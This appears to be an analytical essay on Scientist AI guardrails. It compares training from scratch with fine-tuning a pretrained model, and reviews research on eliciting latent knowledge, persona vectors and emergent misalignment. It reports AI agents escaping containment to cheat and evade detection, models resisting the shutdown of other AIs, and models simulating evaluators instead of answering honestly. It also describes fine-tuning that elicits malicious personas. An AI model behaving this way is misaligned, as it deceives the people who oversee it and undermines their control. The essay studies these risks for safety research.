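Noise puts no useful limit on C_bad either. Fine-tuning that moves each of 8 billion weights by one standard deviation of the noise can make the new weights e^(4 billion) times as probable as they were at the start. C_bad might still be close to 1, since it counts only a rise in the dangerous fraction within a band, but one would have to show this from how the training works.

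The remaining option is to count pretraining as part of training. The start is then random again, and R_shell is the same as for a Predictor trained from scratch. However, C_bad must now cover a long phase in which the network learned to predict raw text. Bengio and colleagues' reasons for expecting a small C_bad assume contextualized data and an objective that is lowest at the posterior. Pretraining has neither, and it rewards the network for imitating deceptive text, such as a swindler's letter, when that text appears in the data.

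If R_shell were 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, C_bad could be as high as 10¹⁹⁹⁹⁴ and the bound would still be one in a million. But if one pretraining run in a thousand led to a Predictor that systematically underestimated the chosen harm, C_bad would have to be at least around 10¹⁹⁹⁹⁷. The bound would then be no better than one in a thousand, and the rarity of dangerous random networks would have provided no protection. One would need to know how often pretraining leads to such a Predictor, and the theorem cannot give that frequency.

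A simpler result in the same paper better supports fine-tuning. If the Predictor converges to the posterior as computation increases, the guarded system becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior itself. This result does not involve starting weights or require a limit on C_bad. Bengio's earlier blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, proposed safety bounds that tighten as computing power grows. On this view, his remark that the outcome depends on the amount of fine-tuning makes sense.

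However, the result assumes convergence, but fine-tuning is attractive because it stops early. Bengio and colleagues assume only that the share of deployment questions with sizeable errors shrinks towards zero, so an inherited habit that appears in one question per million could survive for a long time. The ideal posterior must also be safe over the whole deployment, and checking one answer at a time does not establish this. If each of 10,000 approved answers raised the odds of harm by 0.1% and the effects compounded, the odds would rise almost 22,000-fold.

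The earlier post also offers some support for using existing models. Bengio thought the most serious errors were plausible explanations that the network never generates. He suggested reducing this risk by having the system learn the theories people have already written down. A large pretrained model has already been trained on most of them, but a small model trained from scratch on a limited budget may not have been.

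### Base models and post-trained models

Ordinary pretraining largely satisfies the informal requirement of consequence-invariance. The network is scored on how well it predicts text that is fixed in advance, so nothing it writes can improve its score by changing the world. By contrast, training on human ratings strengthens whatever led a person to react well to the network's answer, and reinforcement learning on tasks rewards the network for what it achieves in a program, on a website or in a simulated office.

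Under the theorem, this makes a base model a better starting point than a post-trained one. Pretraining may favour dangerous Predictors by accident or through imitation, but post-training can favour them directly by selecting, among equally accurate networks, those whose outputs bring about rewarded results. Some of these networks may have learned to influence the people or programs that judge them, which would make them useless as guardrails.

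Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) discusses recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. Coordination between agents is different from one Predictor making consistent errors, but the incidents suggest that post-trained models can sustain the sort of coordinated behaviour that would be very unlikely to arise by chance in a random network.

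However, starting from a base model also carries risk. Wiblin said he was more worried about training models as agents, but Bengio replied that pretraining worried him as well. He pointed to experiments in which models disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from being shut down. He finds this hard to explain as a way of earning rewards, but people protect others like themselves, so he suspects that the models learned it from human text. If he is right, pretraining can satisfy the rule about consequences and still produce a network that acts as though it cared about consequences. The rule was meant to be combined with contextualized data.

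Developers would also need to know how the base model was made. If its pretraining text included many answers from post-trained assistants, it has learned to imitate those as well. The choice of checkpoint is another possible leak, though a small one. Picking the best of eight checkpoints by how well they did after deployment can raise the probability of a dangerous choice at most eightfold, whereas reinforcement learning applies such a preference at every update.

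Developers have trained assistants to be truthful, so a post-trained model may give fewer false answers at first than a base model. That is an advantage for a short fine-tuning run, but it is hard to rely on in a guardrail, because a model trained to give answers that raters approve of may be truthful only where the raters can check. Researchers could compare the two directly by fine-tuning the base and post-trained versions of the same model on the same contextualized data, then testing their harm estimates on cases where an honest answer would displease the person asking.

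### How strong the guarantee is from a random start

If the guarantee is weak, little is lost by giving it up. Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can directly compute R_shell or C_bad in practice, and that they have not formally shown that dangerous Predictors are rare for any specific scenario, so both premises rest on argument.

The argument that random networks are harmless is also narrower than it seems. After training, the Predictor should be in a low-loss band, so it should be compared with random networks that happen to be just as accurate. Those networks are capable by definition. They are also extremely rare, since the chance of guessing all of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly is about 10⁻³⁰¹. Bengio and colleagues recognize that they need the stronger claim that few Predictors are dangerous even among those with the same loss. They support it with the rarity of coordinated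 errors rather than the incompetence of untrained networks.

This narrows the gap between training from scratch and starting from a pretrained language model. At low loss, both lead to capable networks. Training from scratch then helps mainly because the network has never been trained to write like a swindler or a spokesperson, and less because its initial weights are random.

An untrained Predictor can also cause the guardrail to release every answer. The guardrail's decision depends only on how much releasing an answer would raise the estimated probability of harm, and a Predictor that gives roughly 50% to everything estimates no increase. This should be harmless when the answers are meaningless percentages. But if releasing an answer lets a harmful chatbot's reply through, nearly every untrained Predictor is dangerous, so R_shell is close to 1 and the theorem provides no guarantee.

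The appendix describes starting with probabilities near 50% as an advantage, because a guardrail would overlook a harm only if its estimated probability were below some small threshold. That is true of a guardrail that tests the estimated risk itself, but not of one that tests only the increase in risk. Designers could use both tests. They could also rely on the appendix's sharper bound, which treats each band separately, so that dangerous untrained networks would not affect the result for accurate ones.

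Another objection, from the discussion in *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, is that the most accurate model of the data is likely to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses its outputs for their effects. The reason given is that such systems are more general than collections of special-purpose rules. The same discussion includes the reply that developers make predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating, which does not require putting an agent in a box and asking it for forecasts.

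Bengio and colleagues answer that the posterior has the lowest possible loss, and that it can describe agents without being one. A less accurate Predictor with a hidden aim would have to make coordinated errors about harm, which would raise its loss. They also expect that such an aim would appear in the Explainer's statements if it could be put into words, though they admit that a network might encode beliefs that are never expressed in language.

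The rise in loss could be very small. Suppose safety questions make up 1% of the training weight, and on one in 1,000 of them a Predictor reports a 0.1% risk where the posterior gives 10%. With the log penalty, each such error adds about 0.37 to the loss on that question, so the average loss rises by about 3.7 millionths. Answering 51% instead of 50% on every question would raise it about 55 times as much. The dangerous Predictor could easily share a band with harmless ones, or even have a lower loss. Because the penalty may hardly distinguish them, the safety argument relies on dangerous Predictors being rare within the band.

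Bengio and colleagues propose testing this by training many Predictors from independent random starts, grouping them by loss and searching each narrow band for dangerous ones, for example by having people or programs attack them. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small there. For bands that random networks practically never reach, they suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics, or adding controlled noise to training so that it explores the networks with a given loss.

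Finding no dangerous Predictor among 1,000 would prove much less, because the true fraction could still be about 0.3%, far above 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But the same test could compare the two ways of starting. Researchers could train one group of small Predictors from random weights and another from noisy copies of a base model, match them by loss, and count how often each group underestimates the same harms. A few hundred runs would be enough to detect a large difference, though no feasible number could confirm the guarantee.

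## Whether imitation enters through the weights, the training target or human text

A Predictor that starts from random weights can still pick up imitation from an existing language model. Its developers may use one to score explanations, propose them or label the training data, and each use passes on something about what people tend to write. Even without a language model, most of the training data is human writing. Sceptics of Scientist AI think this matters more than the starting weights.

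### Four routes from a language model to the Predictor

Suppose a team trains a Predictor only on medical writing from the decades when most doctors still blamed stomach ulcers on stress. One record describes a clerk with a demanding job and an ulcer. Bacteria caused the ulcer, but a language model trained on the same writing would favour stress as the explanation.

If the team starts the Predictor from that language model, its weights will already link demanding jobs with ulcers. Random initial weights would not contain this link. Fine-tuning might remove it, depending on how strongly such learned associations persist.

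The team might also use the language model to score explanations, as Hu and colleagues did. Even a network with random starting weights would then learn to favour explanations to which the language model assigns high probability. In most of their experiments, the same pretrained model supplied the prior, the likelihood and the sampler's starting weights, so a bias in the results could have come from any of them. Scientist AI has a different target, with a prior that favours short descriptions, but a language model could easily become part of that target too. Bengio's idea of checking latent statements against an ordinary language model is harmless as a test, but training the Predictor to agree with that model would add it to the target.

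Imitation can also enter through the proposed explanations if a language model generates them, which is a tempting option for a team whose untrained Explainer produces only gibberish. In the design of Bengio and colleagues, the Predictor assigns the probabilities, so a biased Explainer does harm mostly by leaving explanations out. If the language model proposes bacteria as the cause in 2% of its attempts, four attempts will miss that explanation 92% of the time. A program can give extra weight to rarely proposed explanations, but only when they appear.

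Finally, a language model may label the data. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio endorsed a labelling plan in which language models also produce the set of verified facts, with some human oversight, starting with claims that 99.9% of people would accept. But later in the interview he described engineers deciding source by source whether the contents count as verified. For machine-checked proofs and program outputs, this decision requires no judgement from a language model.

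The difference matters because wide agreement is a poor test of truth. A test based on agreement among doctors in the 1970s might well have admitted "Stress causes ulcers" as a fact. This kind of mistake is harder to correct than a bias in the weights, because the training target treats every factual record as certain. The ideal Predictor gives a recorded fact a probability of one, however strongly the rest of the data contradicts it.

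Bengio was fairly sure that a small percentage of errors would make little difference. That is plausible if the errors are unrelated. A thousand of them among a million factual records would mislead the Predictor mainly about those thousand subjects. But if all of them were popular beliefs that a language model had mislabeled as facts, the Predictor would also learn that factual syntax marks whatever people agree on.

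Starting from random weights therefore closes only one of the four routes by which imitation can enter a model. LawZero's planned small models, for example, could start from random weights and still learn from data that a language model had labelled.

### A popular explanation that is false

A numerical example illustrates the effect of the target. Suppose the language model assigns stress a prior of 0.30 and bacteria a prior of 0.02, because bacteria rarely appear as a cause in the old medical literature. It assigns the clerk's ulcer a likelihood of 0.4 if stress is the explanation and 0.6 if bacteria are. The table compares the two explanations, then repeats the calculation with the priors swapped.

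| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Share of the weight between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress (false) | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.120 | 91% |
| Bacteria (true) | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.012 | 9% |
| Stress, priors swapped | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.008 | 4% |
| Bacteria, priors swapped | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.180 | 96% |

A perfect sampler gives the false explanation a probability of 91% in one case and 4% in the other. The clerk, the ulcer and its cause are the same in both, and only how often people write each explanation differs. In the first case, more training brings the sampler closer to 91%, whatever weights it started from.

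Verified observations can correct the target. Suppose the clerk takes antibiotics for another illness and his ulcer heals for good. If this outcome has a probability of 0.8 when bacteria caused the ulcer and 0.04 when stress did, the products become 0.0096 and 0.0048, and the share for stress falls to a third. One observation that is 20 times as probable under the true explanation is enough to overcome a lead of ten to one. But the correction requires a scorer that assigns the recovery a higher probability when bacteria caused the ulcer. If the language model gives the recovery a probability of 0.1 in both cases, the shares stay the same.

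The team could also refit the prior, using the expectation-maximization method that Hu and colleagues tried on film reviews. Suppose it has many records like the clerk's, leaves the likelihoods alone, and after each round replaces the prior with the shares that the sampler found. The prior odds in favour of stress start at 15 to 1, and each round multiplies them by 0.4/0.6:

$$15 \to 10 \to 6.7 \to 4.4 \to 3.0 \to 2.0 \to 1.3 \to 0.9$$

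After seven rounds, the bacterial explanation has the higher probability because it predicts the ulcers better, although the system was given no information about which explanation is true. If the language model had assigned the likelihoods the other way round, refitting would have strengthened the popular but mistaken explanation instead.

Hu and colleagues' version also changes the likelihoods, because it trains the language model on the whole text, including the outcome. If every patient in the data has an ulcer, both likelihoods move towards 1. The explanations then predict the data equally well, so the odds stop improving. The data therefore need to include people without ulcers, and the sampler has to propose bacteria at least occasionally.

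Another possible correction is to train the likelihood separately. Hu and colleagues note that their method works with other kinds of explanation as long as some model supplies the likelihood, and that model need not be the one that supplies the prior. The team could train it on hospital records. If the records showed that stress leads to ulcers much less often than the literature claims, the likelihood for stress might fall from 0.4 to 0.04. Both products would then be 0.012 and each explanation would get half the weight, so even this tenfold drop would only cancel the popular explanation's advantage.

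The language model's prior contains real knowledge as well as popular error. In the story of the hungry cat, the prior is what makes a mouse more probable than a vet with a feeding tube. Ignoring the prior would give stress 40% of the weight, but it would also discard that knowledge. Hu and colleagues mention a milder option for generating text, a target that corrects for how probable the text is on its own. A correction has to lower the probability of explanations that people repeat without good reason, but not of those they repeat because they are usually right. Word frequencies alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

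### Why the starting weights may be secondary

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the system would be hard to train without human data, but that training on human data again produces an AI that can play a malicious character. This argument takes up only one sentence of the essay and can be made much stronger.

A network that predicts a swindler's letters well must represent what the swindler wants, what the victim believes and which lie is likely to work. Training on human text rewards this skill whatever the starting weights are, so a randomly initialized network will acquire it if training succeeds. A network that doesn't acquire it will predict people badly and would make a poor guardrail, because a guardrail has to recognize manipulation to estimate the harm from it.

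Contextualization changes the form of the task but still requires this skill, because the Predictor has to estimate how probable such a letter was. Bengio and colleagues also argue that their system should retain enough information to predict text as a language model does. One could use the Predictor to get the probability of each possible next word in a letter beginning "Dear friend", choose a word according to those probabilities, and repeat. With a good Predictor, this process would generate the swindler's letter. The design therefore preserves the ability to play a malicious character, even if the system is trained from scratch.

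The essay also questions whether a system can learn causes without acting, since a correlation in the data may have several causal explanations. A commenter replied that people usually use causal language correctly, so an AI could learn from that. The response was that such a system would only index human knowledge. A system that depends on what people write about causes will also inherit their mistakes. This would be a serious problem if the data contained only opinions, but people also record the results of experiments. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system could learn from any agent's recorded actions and their consequences. For example, a Predictor could learn from a trial of antibiotics for ulcers without running the trial. It would still depend on people having thought of the right experiment, which took them a long time in the case of ulcers.

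Wiblin also questioned Bengio's claim that current language models would start repeating a falsehood such as the flat Earth if they saw it often enough, objecting that they mostly reject conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed that they do, unless the model is playing a believer, and pointed instead to prejudices that most people share. That seems right, because a model can learn to discount a small group that most other writers contradict, but when nearly everyone makes the same mistake, the text offers little to correct it.

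Wiblin could also imagine the method generalizing well from the hard sciences to psychology, or "completely falling apart". Bengio answered that a failure would show up as low confidence, with probabilities far from zero and one. This is a good answer for a Predictor that lacks information, but one that had learned to answer factual questions as if they were about expert opinion might report that opinion with great confidence.

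### Modelling a swindler without acting as one

LawZero replies first by distinguishing predicting agents from being one. Bengio and colleagues argue that an honest Predictor can forecast deception, and even the effects of its own answers, without choosing those answers for their effects. In the interview, Bengio compared the Predictor to a climate model, whose output doesn't depend on whether people will do something stupid with it.

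The distinction is sound, but it does not settle the matter, because ordinary pretraining also teaches only prediction, and Bengio himself suspects that it passes on human drives. A prediction of what a swindler would write becomes a lie when somebody uses it to answer a question about an investment. The reply therefore holds only if the Predictor keeps "The swindler would say that the investment is safe" separate from "The investment is safe".

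Bengio and colleagues expect the latent statements to provide this separation because they have to earn their place by improving predictions. Suppose ten laboratories report that a compound is toxic, and each report on its own has a probability of 0.1. If the reports were independent, the probability of all ten would be 10⁻¹⁰. Now add the latent statement "The compound is toxic", with a prior of 0.1, and suppose that each laboratory reports toxicity with a probability of 0.9 if the statement is true and 0.01 if it is false. Each report still has a probability of about 0.1, but the probability of all ten becomes

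$$0.1 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.9 \times 0.01^{10} \approx 0.035$$

This is about 350 million times as high, so training strongly favours a common cause. But "Toxicologists believe that the compound is toxic" could explain the reports equally well. The two explanations make different predictions about everything other than the reports. If fish die downstream of a factory that releases the compound, its toxicity can explain the deaths, but the toxicologists' belief cannot.

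Bengio and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for claims whose consequences somebody has measured. It is weaker for claims about a minister's motives, where most of the evidence is what people say. There, a latent variable for informed opinion may predict the records almost as well as one for the truth, and the network could attach either variable to the sentence "The minister resigned over the budget". In subjects like this, the human text matters more than the starting weights, although the weights may determine which meaning the network learns first.

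### Reporting a belief or reporting what a human would conclude

This is a version of eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in 2021. For example, a model might be trained to check computer code for errors, with an engineer telling it whether each answer is right. The model could get every answer right by reporting the result of its own analysis or by predicting what the engineer would conclude. If the engineer judges all the training examples correctly, both methods give the same answers and earn the same reward. They give different answers when the code contains an error too subtle for the engineer to find, which is when the developers most need the model's knowledge.

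Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, express the problem as a causal diagram. It contains the facts of the environment, the information available to the model and the evaluator, the model's answer, and the reward. A fact is latent for the evaluator if the evaluator can't observe it directly, so the reward can't depend on it directly. An answer is truthful if it matches the fact, and honest if it is the most probable value according to the model's own beliefs:

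$$\text{honest answer} = \arg\max_y \; \Pr{}_{\text{model}}(Y = y \mid \text{what the model observes})$$

A model that believes a piece of code is sound with probability 0.7 is honest when it answers "correct", even if the code contains an error. Friedl and colleagues show that in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable and well-informed model is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers might therefore seem enough to make a model honest.

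They then prove two results about why that may fail. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the model can learn their pattern, every model that maximizes the reward will simulate the evaluator. For example, an engineer who always overlooks a certain error in date calculations rewards the model for overlooking it too.

The impossibility theorem covers the more favourable case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues consider training methods that do not distinguish between models that behave optimally in the training situations. The honest model and the simulator both do, so such a method may produce either one and cannot guarantee honesty.

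The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It gives no probability that training will produce the simulator, and it does not show that honest models are impossible or even rare. The result depends mostly on the assumption that training is indifferent between solutions. Real training favours some solutions over others, perhaps because they are simpler or closer to the starting weights. Simulating the engineer requires knowledge of the engineer as well as of code, so it may be the more complicated solution for a network that starts with neither. A pretrained language model has already learned a great deal about how engineers judge code, which removes much of that obstacle, but it may also have learned more about whether code works. The theorem does not show which of these advantages would matter more.

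Friedl and colleagues also make the problem easier by assuming that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that every question refers unambiguously to one of those variables, and that the model makes no mistakes about what it observes. They further assume that the model behaves optimally under every change in the environment, which no real system does. Their result applies to methods that judge a model only by its behaviour. They suggest that future methods might use interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, to give feedback on more than behaviour.

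They say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. Whether the results apply depends on the training objective. Bengio and colleagues require an objective that is minimized only by giving the Bayesian posterior for every question in a fixed set, which includes questions about latent statements. Under such an objective, a Predictor that reported expert opinion would have a higher loss wherever that opinion differed from the posterior. The honest Predictor and the simulator would no longer have the same loss, so the impossibility theorem would not apply.

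However, nobody can calculate the posterior for most latent statements, so a real training run can't apply such an objective directly and has to rely on records and consistency checks. A Predictor that interpreted "Bacteria caused the ulcer" as "A well-informed doctor would conclude that bacteria caused the ulcer" might satisfy nearly all of these. The theorem's problem returns if the two interpretations fit the available training signals equally well.

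In the interview, Bengio answered that Scientist AI partly avoids the problem because its latent variables are English sentences. In the original problem, the variables are anonymous, and nobody knows where in the network to look for a belief. Using English sentences helps people find the question they want to ask. But Friedl and colleagues prove their theorem assuming that the developers and the model already share a language, so naming the variables is not enough. The more important part of LawZero's reply is that the statements must improve predictions, because this could give an honest answer a lower loss than a simulated one.

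Bengio and colleagues acknowledge they have only partly solved the problem. They argue their safety guarantee doesn't require a full solution, but this argument relies on coordinated errors raising the loss, and the rise can be very small.

### An experiment to separate the routes

To find out where imitation comes from, researchers would need a world in which they know both the truth and what people believe about it. They could simulate one with a few hundred invented diseases, each with a known cause, and generate reports by writers who are sometimes mistaken or dishonest. They would train a small language model on these reports, then train Predictors with each of the four routes open or closed.

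| Route | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Start from the language model | Start from random weights |
| Target | Score explanations with the language model | Score them with the simulator's own probabilities |
| Proposals | The language model writes the explanations | A program draws evenly from a list of possible causes |
| Labels | The language model decides which records are facts | The simulator supplies the correct labels |

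The researchers would need to test all 16 combinations. If they closed only the route through the weights, the Predictor might remain just as biased because the training target passed on the same preference, and they could wrongly conclude that the starting weights don't matter. LawZero's planned comparison of small models trained from scratch with ordinary models of the same size would not separate the routes' effects either, because it changes the objective and the form of the data at the same time.

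Each combination would run in two versions of the world. The diseases, their causes and the medical measurements would be the same in both, but the true and false explanations would swap popularity, as in the ulcer example. The researchers would then measure how much the Predictor's answers changed. Some change is reasonable because people's opinions are evidence, and in a simulated world the researchers can calculate the right amount. If reversing the popular view should lower the probability of a true explanation from 0.7 to 0.6, but the Predictor lowers it from 0.9 to 0.2, it is giving far too much weight to what people write.

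With five random seeds, the experiment would need 160 training runs, and small models would make that feasible. If the excess change disappeared whenever the starting weights were random, the case for training from scratch would be much stronger. If it disappeared only when the target was independent of the language model, the starting weights would matter less than the score. If it remained with all four routes closed, the sceptics would have good evidence that human text is enough to cause the problem, at least under that training objective.

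The researchers could also ask each Predictor about the same claim twice, as Bengio and colleagues suggest, once as a fact and once as something a person said. A Predictor that separates the two should give a high probability that most doctors in the simulated world blame stress and a low probability that stress is the cause. The simulated reports would be much simpler than real writing, so a large model might behave differently. These paired questions would also work on real text if the training data stopped before the later discoveries, as in the ulcer example.

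## Whether fine-tuning removes the imitation of authors

The training objective of Scientist AI has one best solution, the Bayesian posterior. Enough training should therefore lead a Predictor to the same answers whether it starts from random weights or from a language model. But a short fine-tuning run may leave the mechanisms for imitating authors intact and change only when the network uses them. An unusual question or a little further training could then bring the imitation back.

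### How quickly an inherited error fades

Both outcomes can occur in the same network. In a simple model of training, each step removes a fraction a of an inherited error, so after t steps the error is

$$e_t = (1-a)^t\, e_0$$

How much of an error fine-tuning removes depends on how often the error affects an answer in the training data. An error that affects an answer in every batch might shrink by 1% per step, leaving less than a ten-thousandth of it after 1,000 steps. If it affects an answer in only one batch out of 10,000, it shrinks by about a millionth per step on average, so 99.9% of it remains after 1,000 steps and halving it takes about 700,000. The questions that matter most for a guardrail, such as whether an AI agent is about to copy itself to an outside server, will probably be rare in the training data.

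This model treats errors as separate, whereas in a real network many answers depend on the same weights. If the habit of answering as a company spokesperson causes both common and rare errors, correcting the common ones may correct the rare ones too. But the network may instead learn to drop the habit only in situations the training covers.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his guarantees depend partly on how the network is trained, for example on adding noise to the updates. Noise can eventually erase the influence of a network's starting weights, but for a large network this may take far longer than any fine-tuning run.

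### Characters as directions in a network

Language models represent many character traits in a form that researchers can find and manipulate. Runjin Chen and colleagues described a method for this in 2025. A model answers questions under a prompt that calls for a trait, such as malice, and again under a prompt that calls for its opposite. The researchers average the activations in each set of answers and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the activations, which they call a persona vector:

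$$v = \bar h_{\text{malicious}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

They then add this direction to the activations h while the model answers a neutral question. In the version that Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, use, this step is

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where μ is the typical size of the activations and c sets the strength. If the model now recommends keeping the cash from a neighbour's lost wallet, the direction influences its behaviour and does not merely accompany it. Researchers call this procedure steering.

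To find out when such directions form, Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied the method to 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. A base model does not reliably follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex and let the model continue the description. Usable directions appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, although humour had barely emerged by the end. The method needs fluent text, so the directions may form earlier.

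Adding the early directions also shifted the behaviour of the fully post-trained model, even though their cosine similarity with the directions at the end of pretraining was at first only about 0.3, where 1 would mean an identical direction. Post-training weakened the effect, mostly during direct preference optimization, but did not remove it. The results were similar for Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with a different training recipe.

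This shows that a network can keep a character's direction through all of post-training, but not that the network uses the direction when nobody is steering it. Knowing where an assistant's ordinary behaviour lies among all the characters it could play would give some evidence of whether it does.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped these characters in three post-trained models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 275 roles and collected 1,200 answers per role. The characters differed mainly along one line, which ran from fantastical figures such as bards and ghosts to professionals such as reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was close to the professional end. In Gemma 2 27B, whose base version is also public, the main differences between characters were nearly identical before and after post-training. However, the researchers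 measured the base model's activations while it read the post-trained model's answers, so the test shows that the base model could distinguish the characters, but not that it would have written them the same way.

Context could easily move the models away from the assistant character. When a prompt assigned a persona likely to comply with harmful requests, 65% to 89% of answers were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kind of question without the persona. The models also drifted during simulated conversations about emotional problems or their own nature, even though nothing in those conversations was meant to mislead them. The latest user message predicted well where the next answer would fall on the line. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to the assistant character. Keeping the activations from moving too far outside the assistant's usual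 range cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the benchmark scores.

A fine-tuned Predictor could have a similar weakness. The context in its input might contain a desperate letter or a salesman's pitch for a product, which could activate a character. The Predictor would fail if the pitch moved its estimate of the product's safety further in the salesman's favour than the evidence in the pitch justified. Finding a salesman in the activations would not be a sign of failure, because the Predictor has to model the people whose writing it reads.

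### How a narrow lesson changes a whole character

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user had not requested. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious answers, such as praise for dictators. They called this emergent misalignment. Most of the effect disappeared when the fine-tuning examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

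*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains the result by treating each training example as evidence about the character who is speaking. On this account, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them. The table applies Bayes' rule to three characters, using invented numbers.

| Character | Initial probability | Chance of adding an unrequested flaw | After one example | After two examples |
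|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and helpful | 98.9% | 0.1% | 39.7% | 0.3% |
| Careless | 1.0% | 10% | 40.2% | 28.5% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 50% | 20.1% | 71.2% |

The malicious character would give harmful advice on many subjects, so fine-tuning on flawed code also changes the model's answers on those subjects. If a teacher asks for flawed code, all three characters will probably supply it. Their answers then provide almost no evidence about which character is speaking, so the probability of each hardly changes.

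Taken literally, this calculation gives the malicious character practically all the probability after 6,000 examples. But the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers in only 20% of samples on eight selected questions, and in 6% on a broader set of 48. These figures do not refute the account, because a malicious character might hide its aims some of the time. Still, Marks and colleagues themselves think that equating fine-tuning with Bayesian updating goes somewhat too far.

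Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found more direct evidence inside GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned it on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice produced broad misalignment, while the matching good advice did not. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Out of 2.1 million features, they looked for those that became more active after the bad training and changed the model's behaviour when added to or subtracted from its activations.

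Wang and colleagues named the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona". In ordinary pretraining text, it was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model's answers misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed the misalignment. Several other important features represented sarcasm. Emergent misalignment also appeared when they trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers. A reward is a single number and contains no villainous writing, so the villainous persona probably came from what the model had already learned.

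Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features to their probable sources. Across four open-weight models, adding single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously well-behaved models. The researchers then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. The features that govern a model's conduct respond to characters that people wrote, which is author imitation in quite a literal sense.

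Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether fine-tuning needs such a representation. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a cautious one, so the difference in activations reflected the described speaker. He found the four main directions of this difference for each of four subjects. These directions overlapped by 51% between subjects, compared with less than 0.1% for random directions.

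Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the original directions to a model without the harmful fine-tuning raised its misalignment from zero to as much as 45.4%.

These effects are large, but they come from one model and one independent researcher. The removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, so it may have prevented the model from portraying a reckless adviser at all, rather than just preventing the spread from one subject to others. In Nadaf's runs on flawed code, the version presented as teaching material caused at least as much misalignment as the plain version (4.5% to 8.0% against 1.8% to 5.2%). The control that best supports the character explanation did not reproduce at this scale, although the first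 training step differed in the expected direction.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a rival explanation, that harmful fine-tuning damages the network's ability to keep characters apart. It proposes testing this through harmful fine-tuning with an added objective that preserves the base model's questionnaire answers for each character. If the assistant still turns malicious while the other characters stay distinct, the training must have shifted it towards a different character without a general collapse.

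Either mechanism would harm a Predictor. A collapse would directly damage its predictions, because it has to keep many writers apart to forecast what each would say. A shift of character could come from the supposedly verified facts. If they contained many convenient claims by companies about their products, fine-tuning might favour a corporate spokesperson in every subject, even those with no such claims. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, mild misalignment appeared only once a dataset contained 25% bad health advice or 75% flawed code. But the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active at 5%, when behavioural tests still showed no misalignment.

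The same mechanism could also make fine-tuning look more successful than it is. Training on careful, well-sourced records should favour an honest, careful character, which would improve answers in many subjects at once. A network that still imitated authors would do well on most tests of honesty if it answered as a conscientious fact-checker, at least until some context led it to imitate a different character.

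### Removing a habit or suppressing it

Before researchers could examine characters in this way, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) studied how fine-tuning affects skills. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, they used artificial tasks with known rules, which made it easier to check what a network had learned. They found that fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying capabilities. It usually added a small transformation on top of them, which they called a wrapper, that made an old capability appear to have changed. When they trained the network further on a task where the old capability was useful, that capability returned after only a few updates.

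Quick recovery shows that fine-tuning suppressed a skill rather than removed it, because a network that had lost the skill should need about as long to learn it as one that never had it. Good behaviour also recovers quickly after emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on flawed code and trained it on sound code for 35 steps of four examples each. This reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%. The original good behaviour had evidently survived the harmful training.

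But the model retrained on good health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on a different subject mainly suppresses the spread of misalignment, whereas training on the original subject reverses more of what the network learned. If so, fine-tuning a Predictor on mathematics and physical measurements might improve its answers about politics without removing the habits behind its earlier mistakes.

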